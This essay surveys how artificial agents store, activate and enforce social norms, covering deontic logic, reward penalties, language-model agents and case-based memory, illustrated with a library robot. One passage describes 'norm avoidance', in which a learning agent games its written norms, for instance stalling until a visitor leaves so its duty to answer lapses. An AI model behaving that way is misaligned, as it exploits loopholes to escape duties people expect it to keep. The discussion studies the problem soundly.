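# How Artificial Agents Store, Activate and Enforce Norms

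## What a norm is and what an agent needs to follow one

Norms are a group's informal rules about what its members must, may and must not do in a given situation. Some concern serious matters such as theft and broken promises, while others govern how close to stand to a stranger or how loudly to talk. A norm may also appear in a written law, but *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) points out that it can guide behaviour without one. All human societies appear to have norms, and children know such rules by the time they are three to five years old.

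Psychologists, philosophers and anthropologists study the mental capacity behind this. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics want to build some version of it, because machines increasingly work among people who have norms and expect others to keep them. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives a modest example of a machine that lacks this capacity, a voice assistant that does not know to avoid announcing the weather while its owner is asleep.

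### A rule that people follow and demand

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a definition of a norm intended for people who build agents. A norm is an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community in fact follow the instruction (the norm's prevalence) and demand of one another that they follow it (its normative demand). The instruction can be a prescription, a prohibition or a permission, and philosophers call this its deontic type.

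Both conditions, prevalence and demand, are matters of degree. English has a range of phrases for demand, from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden". Prevalence and demand usually rise together, but while a community's norms are changing, people sometimes keep insisting on a rule that fewer and fewer of them follow. Malle and colleagues do not say how many people are "sufficient". When they asked people to state the norms for various everyday scenes, the rates for the eight most common norms ranged from 94% to 21%. Those figures seem to reflect how much respondents agreed about what the norms are, which is not quite the same as how many people obey them.

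The second condition separates norms from habits and shared tastes. Malle and colleagues give the example of milk in coffee. Many people take it, but nobody insists that others do the same, so it is only a common preference. Queueing to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of one another. A draft of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* makes the same point with a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many queue for it. Someone who only counted how many people did each would find the two behaviours equally common, but only queueing is a norm. A norm directs a particular action in a particular context, whereas values such as fairness or dignity bear on a much wider class of actions across many contexts.

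A community can have a norm that a newcomer knows nothing about. According to Malle and colleagues, an agent represents a norm when it knows that others follow an instruction and demand that it be followed, and it complies when it also tries to follow the instruction for those reasons. By this standard, a robot that is quiet in a library only because its loudspeaker is broken is not complying with a norm, so an assessor who measures only its noise will learn little about whether it understands the rule.

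The definition leaves out sanctions, meaning the costs that others impose on an agent because it broke a norm, from a frown to exclusion. Malle and colleagues accept that violations often lead to sanctions, but they argue that a community might uphold some norm without ever needing any, and that it would be no less a norm for that. Other researchers disagree:

- The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) summarises the view, holds that people follow a social norm because they expect enough others to follow it and expect that others think they should, and may punish them if they do not. A mere convention lacks the threat of punishment. A moral rule differs from both, because people follow it out of conviction whatever others do.
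- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a test of whether AI agents can pick up unfamiliar norms, define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions.
- Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, want a definition that assumes nothing about human psychology, so that it can pick out norms among machines whose inner workings may be quite unlike ours. They look for a regularity in a group's behaviour that members maintain by rewarding or punishing one another. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same water source, the landscape explains the pattern and there is no norm. They also require that similar communities could have settled on something different, as countries did over which side of the road to drive on.

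These disagreements have practical consequences. Treating sanctions as essential to a norm gives an experimenter something to observe, but an agent that recognised norms only by their sanctions would miss the rules that nobody around it ever breaks. Anagnou and Salge's last requirement might exclude a rule that every community arrives at, and warning others of danger may well be one. The definition from Malle and colleagues includes both kinds of rule and distinguishes prevalence from demand, which a designer has to estimate separately. Its weakness is that its account of compliance depends on what an agent knows and why it acts, which nobody can yet determine with confidence for many machines. Anagnou and Salge raise this objection to psychological definitions in general.

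### The Sripada-Stich model

A builder needs to know what must happen inside an agent that has norms, which a definition of norms does not specify. The best-known proposal about humans is in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012), a chapter first published in 2006. It posits two innate mechanisms, one that acquires norms and one that implements them, and draws them as boxes joined by arrows. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) describe the diagram in words in *Long description for the figure in the Psychology of Normative Cognition*.

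One part of the acquisition mechanism picks out behaviour that suggests a norm is in force, and another part infers the rule. A child visiting a library with an aunt, for instance, notices that she whispers and hushes a noisy cousin, and infers a rule against loud talk. Sripada and Stich think this mechanism starts early in life and works automatically. They think people cannot switch it off, though it may wind down by itself at some point after adolescence.

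An arrow shows the inferred rule passing to the execution mechanism. The mechanism's largest box contains a "norm database", a list of rules r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and a capacity for reasoning about them. Two smaller boxes represent compliance motivation and punitive motivation. Once the rule about loud talk is in the database, the child feels some motivation to whisper. The mechanism also detects violations, and when another child starts shouting, it produces an urge to scold or shun the offender.

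Sripada and Stich claim that both motivations are intrinsic. People want to comply with a norm as an end in itself, over and above anything they stand to gain by it, and they also want violators punished for its own sake. The evidence includes experiments in which people pay to punish strangers. People may still break a norm, because other motives, such as self-interest, can outweigh the intrinsic one.

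This is in slight tension with the account of compliance above, in which Malle and colleagues require an agent to follow a norm *because* others follow and demand it. Someone who had absorbed the rule so thoroughly that they kept whispering after everyone else had started to shout would clearly be following a norm on Sripada and Stich's account, but perhaps not on Malle and colleagues'. The two accounts can perhaps be reconciled if the community's behaviour explains how the rule got into the database, and the database explains why the person still follows it. But a designer still has to decide whether a robot should drop a norm once its community has.

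The main argument for the model is that it explains a lot with few parts. If the mechanisms are innate and the rules are learned, that would explain why every society has norms and why their content varies so much between societies. The model also explains why children become angry at rule-breakers even though adults seldom teach them that rule-breakers deserve anger.

Sripada and Stich called their diagram "a first pass" and said that naming mechanisms by the jobs they do is only the first step in building a theory. They left open which cues trigger learning and in what format the mind stores a rule. Other researchers doubt that a dedicated norm system exists. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, expect a mixture of mechanisms that varies between norms and between people.

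The diagram omits several tasks that matter to anyone building an agent. It has no box for working out which stored rules apply at the moment, or to whom they apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds both tasks when it restates the model. The diagram also has no box for resolving a conflict between two rules, or for judging whether a violator was at fault before the urge to punish sets in.

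### A robot in a library

An assistant robot in a public library illustrates these jobs. It can move about, speak, and show text on a screen. It has three norms: keep quiet, answer visitors' questions, and warn people of danger. All three are prescriptions, and people presumably insist on the third far more strongly than on the other two. To follow them as a competent member of staff would, the robot has to do the following, in roughly this order.

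1. **Store the norms.** Some part of the robot must hold them, whether as written rules, as remembered examples or as numerical weights that training has adjusted. Whatever part does this is its norm store.
2. **Learn which norms are in force.** Its designers cannot foresee every local custom. One library may allow conversation in the entrance hall, and another may not.
3. **Activate the right ones.** Features of the situation, such as the room, the hour and who is present, must bring some stored norms to bear on behaviour now and leave the others idle.
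4. **Settle conflicts.** A visitor in the silent reading room asks where the atlases are. An answer spoken aloud breaks one norm and ignoring the visitor breaks another. The screen offers a way out, but it will not help if a shelf is about to fall on someone who is looking the other way.
5. **Produce motivation to comply.** An active norm has to carry weight against the robot's other goals, including finishing its rounds on time.
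6. **Detect violations and assign blame.** DARPA (2017), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used a phone ringing in a quiet library to illustrate how people apply social norms by intuition. The ringing is easy to detect. Whether its owner is to blame depends on what they caused, what they intended, what reasons they had and what they could have done instead.
7. **Sanction, and respond to sanctions.** The robot may need to remind the owner of the rule, or to call a librarian. It will also attract glares of its own. Li and colleagues, following earlier work, use the term normative competence for the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust one's conduct.

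A robot may do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, it might recite the rule about quiet when asked but fail to detect that it has entered the reading room.

### Three tools for building one

Researchers have mostly used three kinds of machinery for these jobs. The oldest is deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, which Georg Henrik von Wright established as a discipline in 1951. It borrows from the logic of necessity and possibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* traces the comparison back many centuries. Just as a thing is possible when its opposite is not necessary, an action is permitted when refraining from it is not obligatory. Writing O for "it is obligatory that", P for "it is permitted that" and F for "it is forbidden that", the standard definitions are:

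P(A) = not O(not A)

F(A) = O(not A)

The analogy between obligation and necessity fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people often don't do what they are obliged to do. We therefore can't infer from O(A) whether A happens.

A program can draw conclusions from norms in this form. Given O(the robot is quiet), it can derive that making noise is forbidden. If it also has O(the robot speaks up) and the fact that speaking up makes noise, it can derive that no action satisfies both obligations. Olson's system produces such entries from ordinary English, turning the sentence "You should not eat in the library" into a frame with a deontic operator, a behaviour and a context. Because the plain operators have no degrees, they reveal the conflict between staying quiet and giving a warning but not which should take priority.

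The Markov decision process handles choice over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five elements: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P of moving from one state to another after an action, a reward function R that returns a number for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the library robot a state might record where it is, who is nearby and whether anyone is waiting for an answer. The robot looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

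r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps from now counts as 8.1 now. If the designer knows all five elements, the robot can compute a good policy in advance, at least when the problem is small. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the transition probabilities are usually unknown, in which case the agent has to learn a policy from experience. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for doing this by trial and error.

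Norms can enter such a model through the reward. Li and colleagues subtract λω from their agent's task reward, where ω is 1 if the community sanctions the agent at that step and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the library robot earns 5 points for answering a question aloud, loses 8 if it is sanctioned, and earns nothing for staying silent. If a sanction is certain, speaking nets −3 and the robot stays silent. If people object only half the time, speaking earns 5 − 4 = 1 on average, and the robot talks. It stays silent only when it expects somebody to object, which differs from what Sripada and Stich mean by intrinsic motivation. A designer could instead penalize the violation itself. In *NormGym* the two designs would have the same effect, because the simulated community sanctions every violation immediately.

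The newest tool is the language-model agent. A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A program turns the model into an agent by describing the current situation to it. The model writes out some reasoning and picks an action, the program carries the action out, and the cycle repeats. Li and colleagues placed agents of this kind in small simulated cafés and shops governed by a hidden norm, where they could move in four directions or wait. At each step the model received the scene, its previous ten steps and a record of the violations it had seen, then revised a written guess about the norm. After 200 steps the experimenters froze the guess and gave it to the model for a series of new episodes. The best model completed its task without any violations in 55.3% of these episodes.

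Such an agent can hold norms in its trained weights or in the text it is currently processing. Li and colleagues deliberately chose arbitrary norms, such as a ban on using a particular exit, so that the weights would be of little help. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would follow a rule such as keeping quiet in a library, which it has presumably met many times in training.

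## Storing norms as explicit rules

The most direct way to build a norm store is to write each norm in a notation that a program can reason with. The designer must then decide what each norm should contain. A formula such as O(the robot is quiet) leaves out where the robot must be quiet, how strongly people insist on it, and when the duty ends.

### Conditional duties and Chisholm's puzzle

The obvious way to add a context is an "if … then" sentence. Malle and colleagues write it as

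C → D(A)

where C is a context, A is an action, and D stands for any of the deontic operators. "If the robot is in the library, it must be quiet" becomes in-library → O(quiet). Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, encode a handful of library norms in this form, including a duty to be quiet, a permission to read and a ban on yelling.

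The arrow causes the problem because, in ordinary logic, "if C then X" is false only when C is true and X is false. The whole sentence is therefore true whenever C is false. For example, "if the robot is in the library, it must shout" is true while the robot is out in the car park.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how badly this affects reasoning about duties that arise only after someone has failed in another duty. His own example concerned a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. For a library version, suppose that the robot can display an apology on its screen, and that its loudspeaker has just gone off in the reading room:

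1. The robot ought to be quiet.
2. If it is quiet, it ought not to display an apology.
3. If it is not quiet, it ought to display an apology.
4. It is not quiet.

These four sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A good notation should preserve both facts. With q for "the robot is quiet" and a for "the robot displays an apology", a natural translation is:

O(q)

O(q → not a)

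not q → O(a)

not q

In standard deontic logic, if q is obligatory and it is obligatory that q implies "not a", then "not a" is obligatory. The top two lines therefore give O(not a), while the bottom two give O(a). The robot must both display an apology and not display one, which is a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

A designer can remove the contradiction by writing the rule against needless apologies as q → O(not a), which has the same C → D(A) form as the other conditional. But the robot is not quiet, so q is false, which makes the rewritten rule automatically true. Its opposite, q → O(a), is true for the same reason. The rewritten rule is no longer substantive, because it follows trivially from q being false.

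The other way to avoid the problem is to write the duty to apologise after a noise as O(not q → a). This formula follows from O(q) alone, but so does O(not q → the robot plays music). The notation therefore gives no guidance about what to do after a noise, which the rule was meant to provide. A designer can't ignore this problem, because many duties arise only after something has gone wrong, such as apologising, repairing damage and reporting a fault.

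### Relating an action to a context

Malle and colleagues mention the "unattractive properties" of the arrow and offer an alternative, D(A, C), in which the operator takes the action and the context together. Because this operator isn't built from an arrow, a false context no longer makes the norm true. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to comply with norms, uses the similar notation O(p | q) for a duty to do p if q is the case.

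Malle and colleagues don't spell out when D(A, C) is true. Logicians commonly answer by ranking possible situations from best to worse. O(A, C) then holds if A is true in all the best situations among those where C is true. For the robot the ranking might run:

1. quiet, with no apology
2. quiet, with an apology
3. noisy, with an apology
4. noisy, with no apology

The robot ought to be quiet because the best situation overall is a quiet one. It ought to apologize if it makes a noise and not apologize if it stays quiet, because the best noisy situation includes an apology and the best quiet one doesn't. These three duties hold without contradiction, and none of them follows merely from the fact that the robot has made a noise.

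The drawback of this solution is that a program can no longer combine O(a, not q) with the fact that the robot is noisy and conclude outright that the robot ought to apologise. The designer has to add a rule about which facts the robot should treat as settled. That is easy for a noise that is already over. But if the robot is still making the noise and could stop, treating it as settled would let the robot display its apology and keep making the noise.

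### Degrees of demand

The operators described so far are all-or-nothing. Malle and colleagues let D take any value from 0 to 1 to show how strongly a norm demands or forbids an action, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. "Permitted" here means optional, which is narrower than in deontic logic, where anything obligatory is also permitted.

Some evidence suggests that people think of norms in grades. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle asked English speakers to rank 23 terms for prescribed actions, or 23 terms for prohibited ones, by strength. On average, one person's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. People would have no reason to agree on an order if the terms were just synonyms. In a second study, new participants rated a smaller selection of terms on a scale from 1 to 10, and for the terms used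 in both studies, the average ratings correlated with the earlier ranks at 0.98. For example, prohibitions increase in strength from "frowned upon" through "unacceptable" and "barred" to "forbidden", and prescriptions from "appropriate" through "expected" and "insisted on" to "required".

These studies are reasonably good evidence that the words form an order. They don't measure how strongly the users of any particular library insist on quiet, because the participants judged the words without an action to apply them to. Malle also notes that norm strength, unlike probability, has no mathematical theory that would fix the numbers. A value of 0.75 is a convention for recording that one demand is stronger than another.

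### Two kinds of interval

A robot will usually be unsure of a community's norms, so a designer may want the robot to store an interval as well as a single number. Researchers have proposed two kinds of interval, which look alike but mean different things.

Malle and colleagues describe a confidence interval around the estimate of demand. They report a proposal to let this interval represent prevalence too, on the idea that a norm's value is less certain when fewer people follow it. That seems to conflate how many people follow a norm with how certain the robot is about demand, which a robot should keep separate. Suppose a robot has spent a year in a library where everyone insists on quiet but half of them talk anyway, and has spent only a morning in another library. The interval would be wide for both, even though the robot has plenty of evidence about demand in the first. Elsewhere in the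 paper, they ask for a separate prevalence parameter, which looks like the safer design.

The other interval, from Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, measures how far the evidence supports the claim that a deontic operator applies at all. They use Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence that divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers but can leave some uncommitted. If a robot's evidence puts 0.6 on "people may talk here" and 0.1 on "people may not talk here", leaving 0.3 uncommitted, the robot stores the interval [0.6, 0.9]. The lower end is the weight in favour, and the upper end is 1 minus the weight against.

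This notation distinguishes evenly balanced evidence, written [0.5, 0.5], from no evidence, written [0, 1]. A single probability would naturally be 0.5 in both cases. In one of their simulations, Sarathy and colleagues gave an agent people's answers about what is allowed in a library and a boardroom. Of the people asked, 42% had said that talking was allowed in the library, and the agent's final interval for that permission was [0.27, 0.64]. The agent received no answers about drinking in the library, and its interval for that permission was still [0, 1] at the end.

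A designer must not confuse this interval with a point on the demand scale. In one of their examples, "talking is obligatory in the library" has the interval [0, 0.3], centred on 0.15, which means only that the agent is fairly confident that nobody has a *duty* to talk. On the demand scale, 0.15 would mean that the community almost forbids talking. A complete entry needs both a level of demand and a measure of how good the evidence is.

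### The robot's three norms

With invented figures, and using the interval around demand, the library robot's entries might look like this:

| Action A | Context C | Demand D(A, C) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| be quiet | the robot is in the library | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| answer the question | a visitor has asked one | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| warn the person | someone is in danger | 0.98 | 0.95 to 1 |

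The wide interval for answering reflects doubt about whether visitors expect an answer from a machine or would rather ask the staff. The three contexts are a place, something a visitor does, and a hazard that may occur anywhere, so all three can hold at once. When they do, the numbers give the robot some basis for choosing which norm to follow. Methods for making that choice, some of which write norms in temporal logic (the logic of what holds at different times), belong in the discussion of norm conflicts.

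The designer's description of the action matters as much as the number. "Answer the question" lets the robot use its screen. If the designer had written "answer aloud", using the screen would no longer satisfy the norm, and the robot would face a conflict that the community did not create.

### When a norm starts and stops applying

Many norms apply for a limited time, and agents that carry out plans need to know when. Belief-desire-intention agents, a long-standing design for such programs, keep separate records of what they take to be true, what they aim to bring about, and which plans they have committed to. In *NoA*, Kollingbaum and Norman (2003) present an agent architecture that adds norms to this kind of practical reasoning. An obligation gives the agent a motive to achieve a state of affairs or perform an action, a prohibition restricts what it does, and a permission allows it to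 pursue certain activities. They tested the architecture on automated business transactions, where agents must carry out contracts correctly for others to trust them.

Contracts show why such an agent needs to know more than what to do. A buyer's duty to pay may begin when the goods arrive and end when the seller has the money. A norm for an agent of this kind therefore carries an activation condition, which brings it into force, and an expiry condition, which ends it. For the library robot:

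- The duty to be quiet begins when the robot enters the library and ends when it leaves.
- The duty to answer begins when a visitor asks something and ends when the visitor has an answer or walks away.
- The duty to warn begins when the robot detects a hazard near someone and ends when that person is out of danger.

The robot must stay quiet for as long as the duty to be quiet is in force, but it discharges the duty to answer by giving one good answer. The general rule about answering must also create a separate duty for each question. If two visitors ask questions at the same moment, the robot has two duties, and answering one visitor discharges only one of them.

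Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021) built this kind of structure into a model called T-NORM. Each norm has an activation condition, a class of regulated actions, and limits on when the agent should or should not perform them. A designer can suspend an obligation or prohibition by adding a permission or an exemption. The researchers write these components in OWL 2, a standard language for describing classes of things and the relations between them, so that existing reasoning software can help determine whether an agent has fulfilled or violated a norm. If the library allows a minute for an answer, the program can mark the duty as violated when the robot hasn't answered within that minute. Without a time limit, the robot could put off answering indefinitely without violating the duty.

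Malle and colleagues similarly give each deontic type a different role. In their proposal, a prescription creates a goal whose priority depends on the level of demand, a permission affirms a goal the agent already has, and a prohibition stops the agent from pursuing a goal by forbidden means. They warn that comparing every step of every possible plan with every stored norm could quickly require too much computation. The agent could instead compare a goal with the short list of prescriptions for its current context, and ask for clarification when it finds no match.

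### Rules about what counts as what

A robot that measures sound only in decibels can't apply a norm against noise unless it has a way to determine which measurements count as noise. Philosophers call a rule of the form "A counts as B in context Y" a constitutive norm, and a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do a regulative norm. The distinction owes much to John Searle, who studied how societies build institutional facts, such as a theft, out of brute facts about who moved what.

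Alcaraz gives the example of a shop. Taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided that the person is not the manager of the store. The prohibition on stealing can then be very short, because the constitutive rule does the work of identifying a theft. In the library, a designer might write:

- In the reading room, any sound above 45 decibels counts as noise.
- In the entrance hall, any sound above 65 decibels counts as noise.
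- Anywhere, a shelf leaning over a person counts as danger.

The regulative norms can stay the same if the library changes its threshold or opens a new room. But a mistake in one of these definitions will affect every norm that uses the defined word.

Constitutive rules also connect written norms to the Markov decision process. Alcaraz describes a labelled version of that model, in which a function labels each state with simple statements such as "reading room" and "60 decibels". A program applies the constitutive rules to these labels, finds that the robot is making noise, and checks this against the regulative norms. Earlier work by Neufeld, on which Alcaraz builds, uses this method to tell a learning agent when it has violated a norm. The agent can then learn by trial and error while its norms stay readable to people.

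### Norm networks

A long unsorted list of such entries would be slow to search, and it probably isn't how people hold their norms. Malle and colleagues suggest a network in which each node is an instruction to act, with its level of demand attached. A link between two nodes represents the probability that both become active in the same context. "Be quiet" and "return books to the desk" would have a strong link because both apply in a library, while "be quiet" and "wait for the green light" would have hardly any. They expect each context to have a core of important or widely shared norms, with weaker ones at the periphery. They also expect the norms for particular contexts to form tight clusters, with short paths between them.

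Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's main evidence is that people name different norms for different scenes. In their experiment, 100 people recruited online each looked at four pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a jogging path and a boardroom, and typed what one is supposed, allowed or not allowed to do there. Of the seven prescriptions people mentioned most often for each of eight scenes, 95% came up for only one scene. For permissions, the figure was 84%.

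Prohibitions tend to be less specific to a scene than prescriptions. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) analysed the ten most common norms of each type for each of eight scenes. Of the prescriptions, 87.5% were unique to one scene, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions. People also produced fewer prohibitions, about five per scene against more than six prescriptions, and agreed less about them. A store organised by scene therefore suits prescriptions better than prohibitions, many of which a designer could write once and apply in several scenes.

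The 95% figure is easy to overinterpret because it measures how seldom people *mention* the same norm for two scenes. In a second study, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues showed people a scene and a series of actions, and asked whether people were supposed to do each action there. Participants said yes to about 95% of the prescriptions that earlier participants had listed for that scene, and to about 51% of those listed for other scenes. A norm may well apply where nobody thinks to mention it, and the researchers conclude that true context specificity may be lower than their listing task suggested. The scenes were also quite unlike one another, and eight kinds of restaurant would presumably have had far more norms in common.

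The same caution applies to the agreement rates of 94% to 21% for the eight most common norms. In *Mental Representations*, Sarathy and colleagues report that 84% of participants listed reading as something one may do in a library, but only 32% listed using computers. When other participants judged whether each of the seven most common library permissions was allowed, they said yes 99% of the time. A low rate in the listing task shows that a norm comes to mind less readily, so it would be a mistake to enter 0.32 in a norm store as the community's level of support for using computers.

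There is less evidence for the network itself. Malle, Bello and Scheutz reported in 2019 that the norms people listed for a scene clustered into networks of this kind, but according to the 2021 paper there is as yet no direct evidence about how norms are organised in the mind. The only hint in that paper is that people tend to list more widely shared norms earlier, and the correlation is modest (−0.26). The paper also leaves open whether norms link to one another in memory or become active together only because the features that trigger them occur together. The network may still be a convenient way for an engineer to organise a store of norms, whether or not people have one.

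According to the 2021 paper, a network that borrows its links from a general model of word meaning could easily mix up instructions, because those links are based on semantic similarity. Tables and chairs, for example, are closely associated in memory, but people are expected to eat at tables and sit on chairs.

### Advantages and costs of written rules

The clearest advantage of written norms is that people can inspect them. A librarian who wants to know why the robot stayed silent can look up the entry that applied, along with its context and level of demand. Malle and colleagues contrast this with agents that learn only to behave like the people around them. Such an agent may act correctly, but it can't express what it has learned, and it can't recognise that two norms conflict because it has no representation of either.

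Written norms also let a program prove what the robot may or may not do. For example, the program can infer from the decibel rule and the duty of quiet that the robot may not use its vacuum attachment in the reading room. It can also search the stored norms for conflicts before the robot encounters them. These guarantees depend on the rules and labels being correct. If the robot mistakes the reading room for the entrance hall, it can be too loud even though its reasoning is valid.

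The rules are similarly easy to edit. If the library decides to allow conversation on Friday evenings, someone can add a rule without retraining the robot, then check which other rules it affects.

The main drawback of explicit rules is the labour of writing them all down. Because norms are so specific to their scenes, a robot needs to consider only a few at a time, but the person writing them can reuse very little from one scene to the next. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues chose their pictures from a list of 40 typical settings. If each setting had ten common prescriptions and 87.5% of them appeared nowhere else, a designer would have to write 350 prescriptions that each served a single setting. That figure is probably too high, since a longer list would include more settings that resemble one another, but it also leaves out prohibitions, constitutive rules and less common norms.

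Alcaraz points out that designers often have to write norms by hand, and that it may be even harder to find the reasons that suspend a norm and the further reasons that restore it. In Alcaraz's assessment, the amount of expert knowledge that Neufeld's system needs in advance severely limits how far it can scale. More generally, Alcaraz finds that reasoning from explicit norms often works poorly in large and uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear.

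Even a careful designer will leave gaps in the rules, and some of the most serious prohibitions are among the easiest to miss. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues observe that some beaches need an explicit rule against nudity because others allow it, but no beach needs one against murder. A designer who compiled the rules by asking people what is forbidden at the beach might therefore never hear about murder. If the robot's program permits everything that isn't explicitly forbidden, it will permit any action whose prohibition is missing. If it forbids everything that isn't explicitly permitted, the robot will be unable to do most harmless things. An interval of [0, 1] at least records that the answer is unknown, so the robot can ask someone.

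The written conditions can also become loopholes. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when a learning agent games its norms, much as other agents exploit flaws in a reward function. Suppose the library robot earns points for finishing its rounds, and its duty to answer a question expires when the visitor walks away. It may learn to keep its distance until the visitor gives up, without violating any stored norm. Alcaraz doubts that writing conditions more carefully is a plausible general solution, given how often conceptual flaws have gone unnoticed in the history of computer science.

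## Holding norms without written rules

An agent can behave as a rule requires without storing that rule. A child who lowers her voice in libraries may have no sentence about quiet in her mind. Heyes (2024) points out in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that an observer can describe any regularity in nature with a rule. Instead of storing rules, an agent might judge new acts by remembered cases, pick up habits through reward and imitation, or rely on a network that predicts what someone in its position would do. Each method would spare designers much of the work of writing norms down, though each makes it harder to find out which norms the agent has.

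### Judging by stored cases

Sripada and Stich left open the format of their "norm database", but they were drawn to exemplar theory, which psychologists developed to explain how people sort things into categories. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the theory as one in which a person's concept of a cat consists of all the cats that person remembers. A norm database of this kind would hold scenes, such as stealing from a church collection plate, stored as forbidden, and keeping a deathbed promise, stored as required. A person would then judge a new act by how closely it resembled the forbidden scenes and the required ones.

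Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed a way to calculate this in 1978. Their method compares two cases feature by feature, scoring 1 for a match and some number between 0 and 1 for a mismatch, and then multiplies the scores. Suppose the library robot has to decide whether it may whisper an answer to a visitor in the silent reading room. It remembers four cases, and every mismatch in room, volume or purpose scores 0.5:

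| Stored case | Verdict | Differs in | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Friends whisper gossip in the reading room | wrong | purpose | 0.5 |
| B. A man talks aloud on his phone in the reading room | wrong | purpose, volume | 0.25 |
| C. A librarian whispers an answer in the entrance hall | acceptable | room | 0.5 |
| D. A librarian answers aloud in the entrance hall | acceptable | room, volume | 0.25 |

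If the robot consults all four cases, the verdicts tie at 0.75. But Sripada and Stich think it more plausible that people consult only the cases that recent events and emotions have "primed". If a reader has just complained about the whispering friends, the robot recalls A, B and D. "Wrong" then scores 0.75 and "acceptable" 0.25, so the robot stays silent. An hour later, if the robot has been watching a librarian whisper in the hall, it recalls B, C and D instead. The scores are reversed and the robot whispers, although the act and the stored cases haven't changed.

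The mismatch scores also affect the result. If a difference in room scores 0.2 rather than 0.5, C falls to 0.2 and D to 0.1, and "wrong" wins by 0.75 to 0.3 even when the robot consults all four cases. Part of the norm is in the scores, and someone who read only the cases would miss it.

Sripada and Stich suggest that priming could explain why the emotional slant of a description affects moral judgments. Exemplars might also explain why people teach morality through myths and parables, which would give learners good cases to remember. Sripada and Stich describe all this as speculation. Inconsistent verdicts may be true to human psychology, but they would be a defect in a library robot. A designer could prevent the inconsistency that comes from priming by making the robot search its whole memory each time.

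A harder problem for exemplar accounts is that people sometimes make reflective judgments that seem to go beyond similarity, an objection that *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* also reports. For example, a whispered threat closely resembles a whispered answer unless the stored exemplars record what the speaker said. Sripada and Stich allow that people may use exemplars for quick judgments and general principles when they have time to think.

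Engineers have used case memories for decades. *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning* (2014) traces the earliest such systems to Roger Schank's model of memory, and describes later work by Edwina Rissland's group on precedents in legal judgment. A current example is the automated judge in *Workerville* (2026), a study of the safety of AI agents. To assess a record of an agent's behaviour, a program turns the record into a list of 512 numbers and finds the three most similar cases that people have already labelled. The program first excludes any copy of that record from the labelled cases, so that the judge can't look up the answer. A language model then receives the three cases, their labels, the reasons for those labels and a written definition of what to look for, and returns a verdict. The system therefore combines a rule with exemplars.

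### Ordinary learning or a dedicated mechanism

An exemplar store could still be part of a mechanism that evolved specifically for norms. Sripada and Stich believe that people have such a mechanism, partly because even isolated societies have norms, which show no sign of having spread from a single origin. They also cite how early and reliably children acquire norms. Three- and four-year-olds reason better about what someone must do than about comparable matters of fact. A study of 15 small-scale societies found that much of the variation in adults' norms of fairness was already present among children by age nine. Sripada and Stich find it hard to see how anything but innate mechanisms could explain such facts.

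Heyes offers other explanations. Societies that face similar problems of cooperation, and whose members share the same general abilities to learn, could each arrive at norms independently. Reading shows that a capacity can be important without being innate. Early development is evidence of innateness only if children have had too little opportunity to learn, but adults give them many opportunities by constantly revealing their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks.

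Heyes proposes instead that norm-following begins with processes people share with many other animals. For example, a Victorian child stands when an adult enters the room and gets a smile. She may also see other children get smiles for standing. With repetition, standing becomes a habit, and the feeling of standing up becomes pleasant in itself because smiles have so often followed it. She now seems to comply for the sake of complying, although the motive grew out of ordinary reward.

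The way she first enforces the norm may be just as simple. Unfamiliar behaviour makes people uncomfortable, so she is unfriendly to a child who stays seated. Her unfriendliness discourages the other child even if she doesn't intend it as punishment.

The ability to reason about what is allowed or required comes later. Heyes thinks children build it largely through conversation. She calls it a "cognitive gadget", a specialised way of thinking that people inherit through culture rather than genes. On this view, adults do have norm-specific thoughts, including explicit rules.

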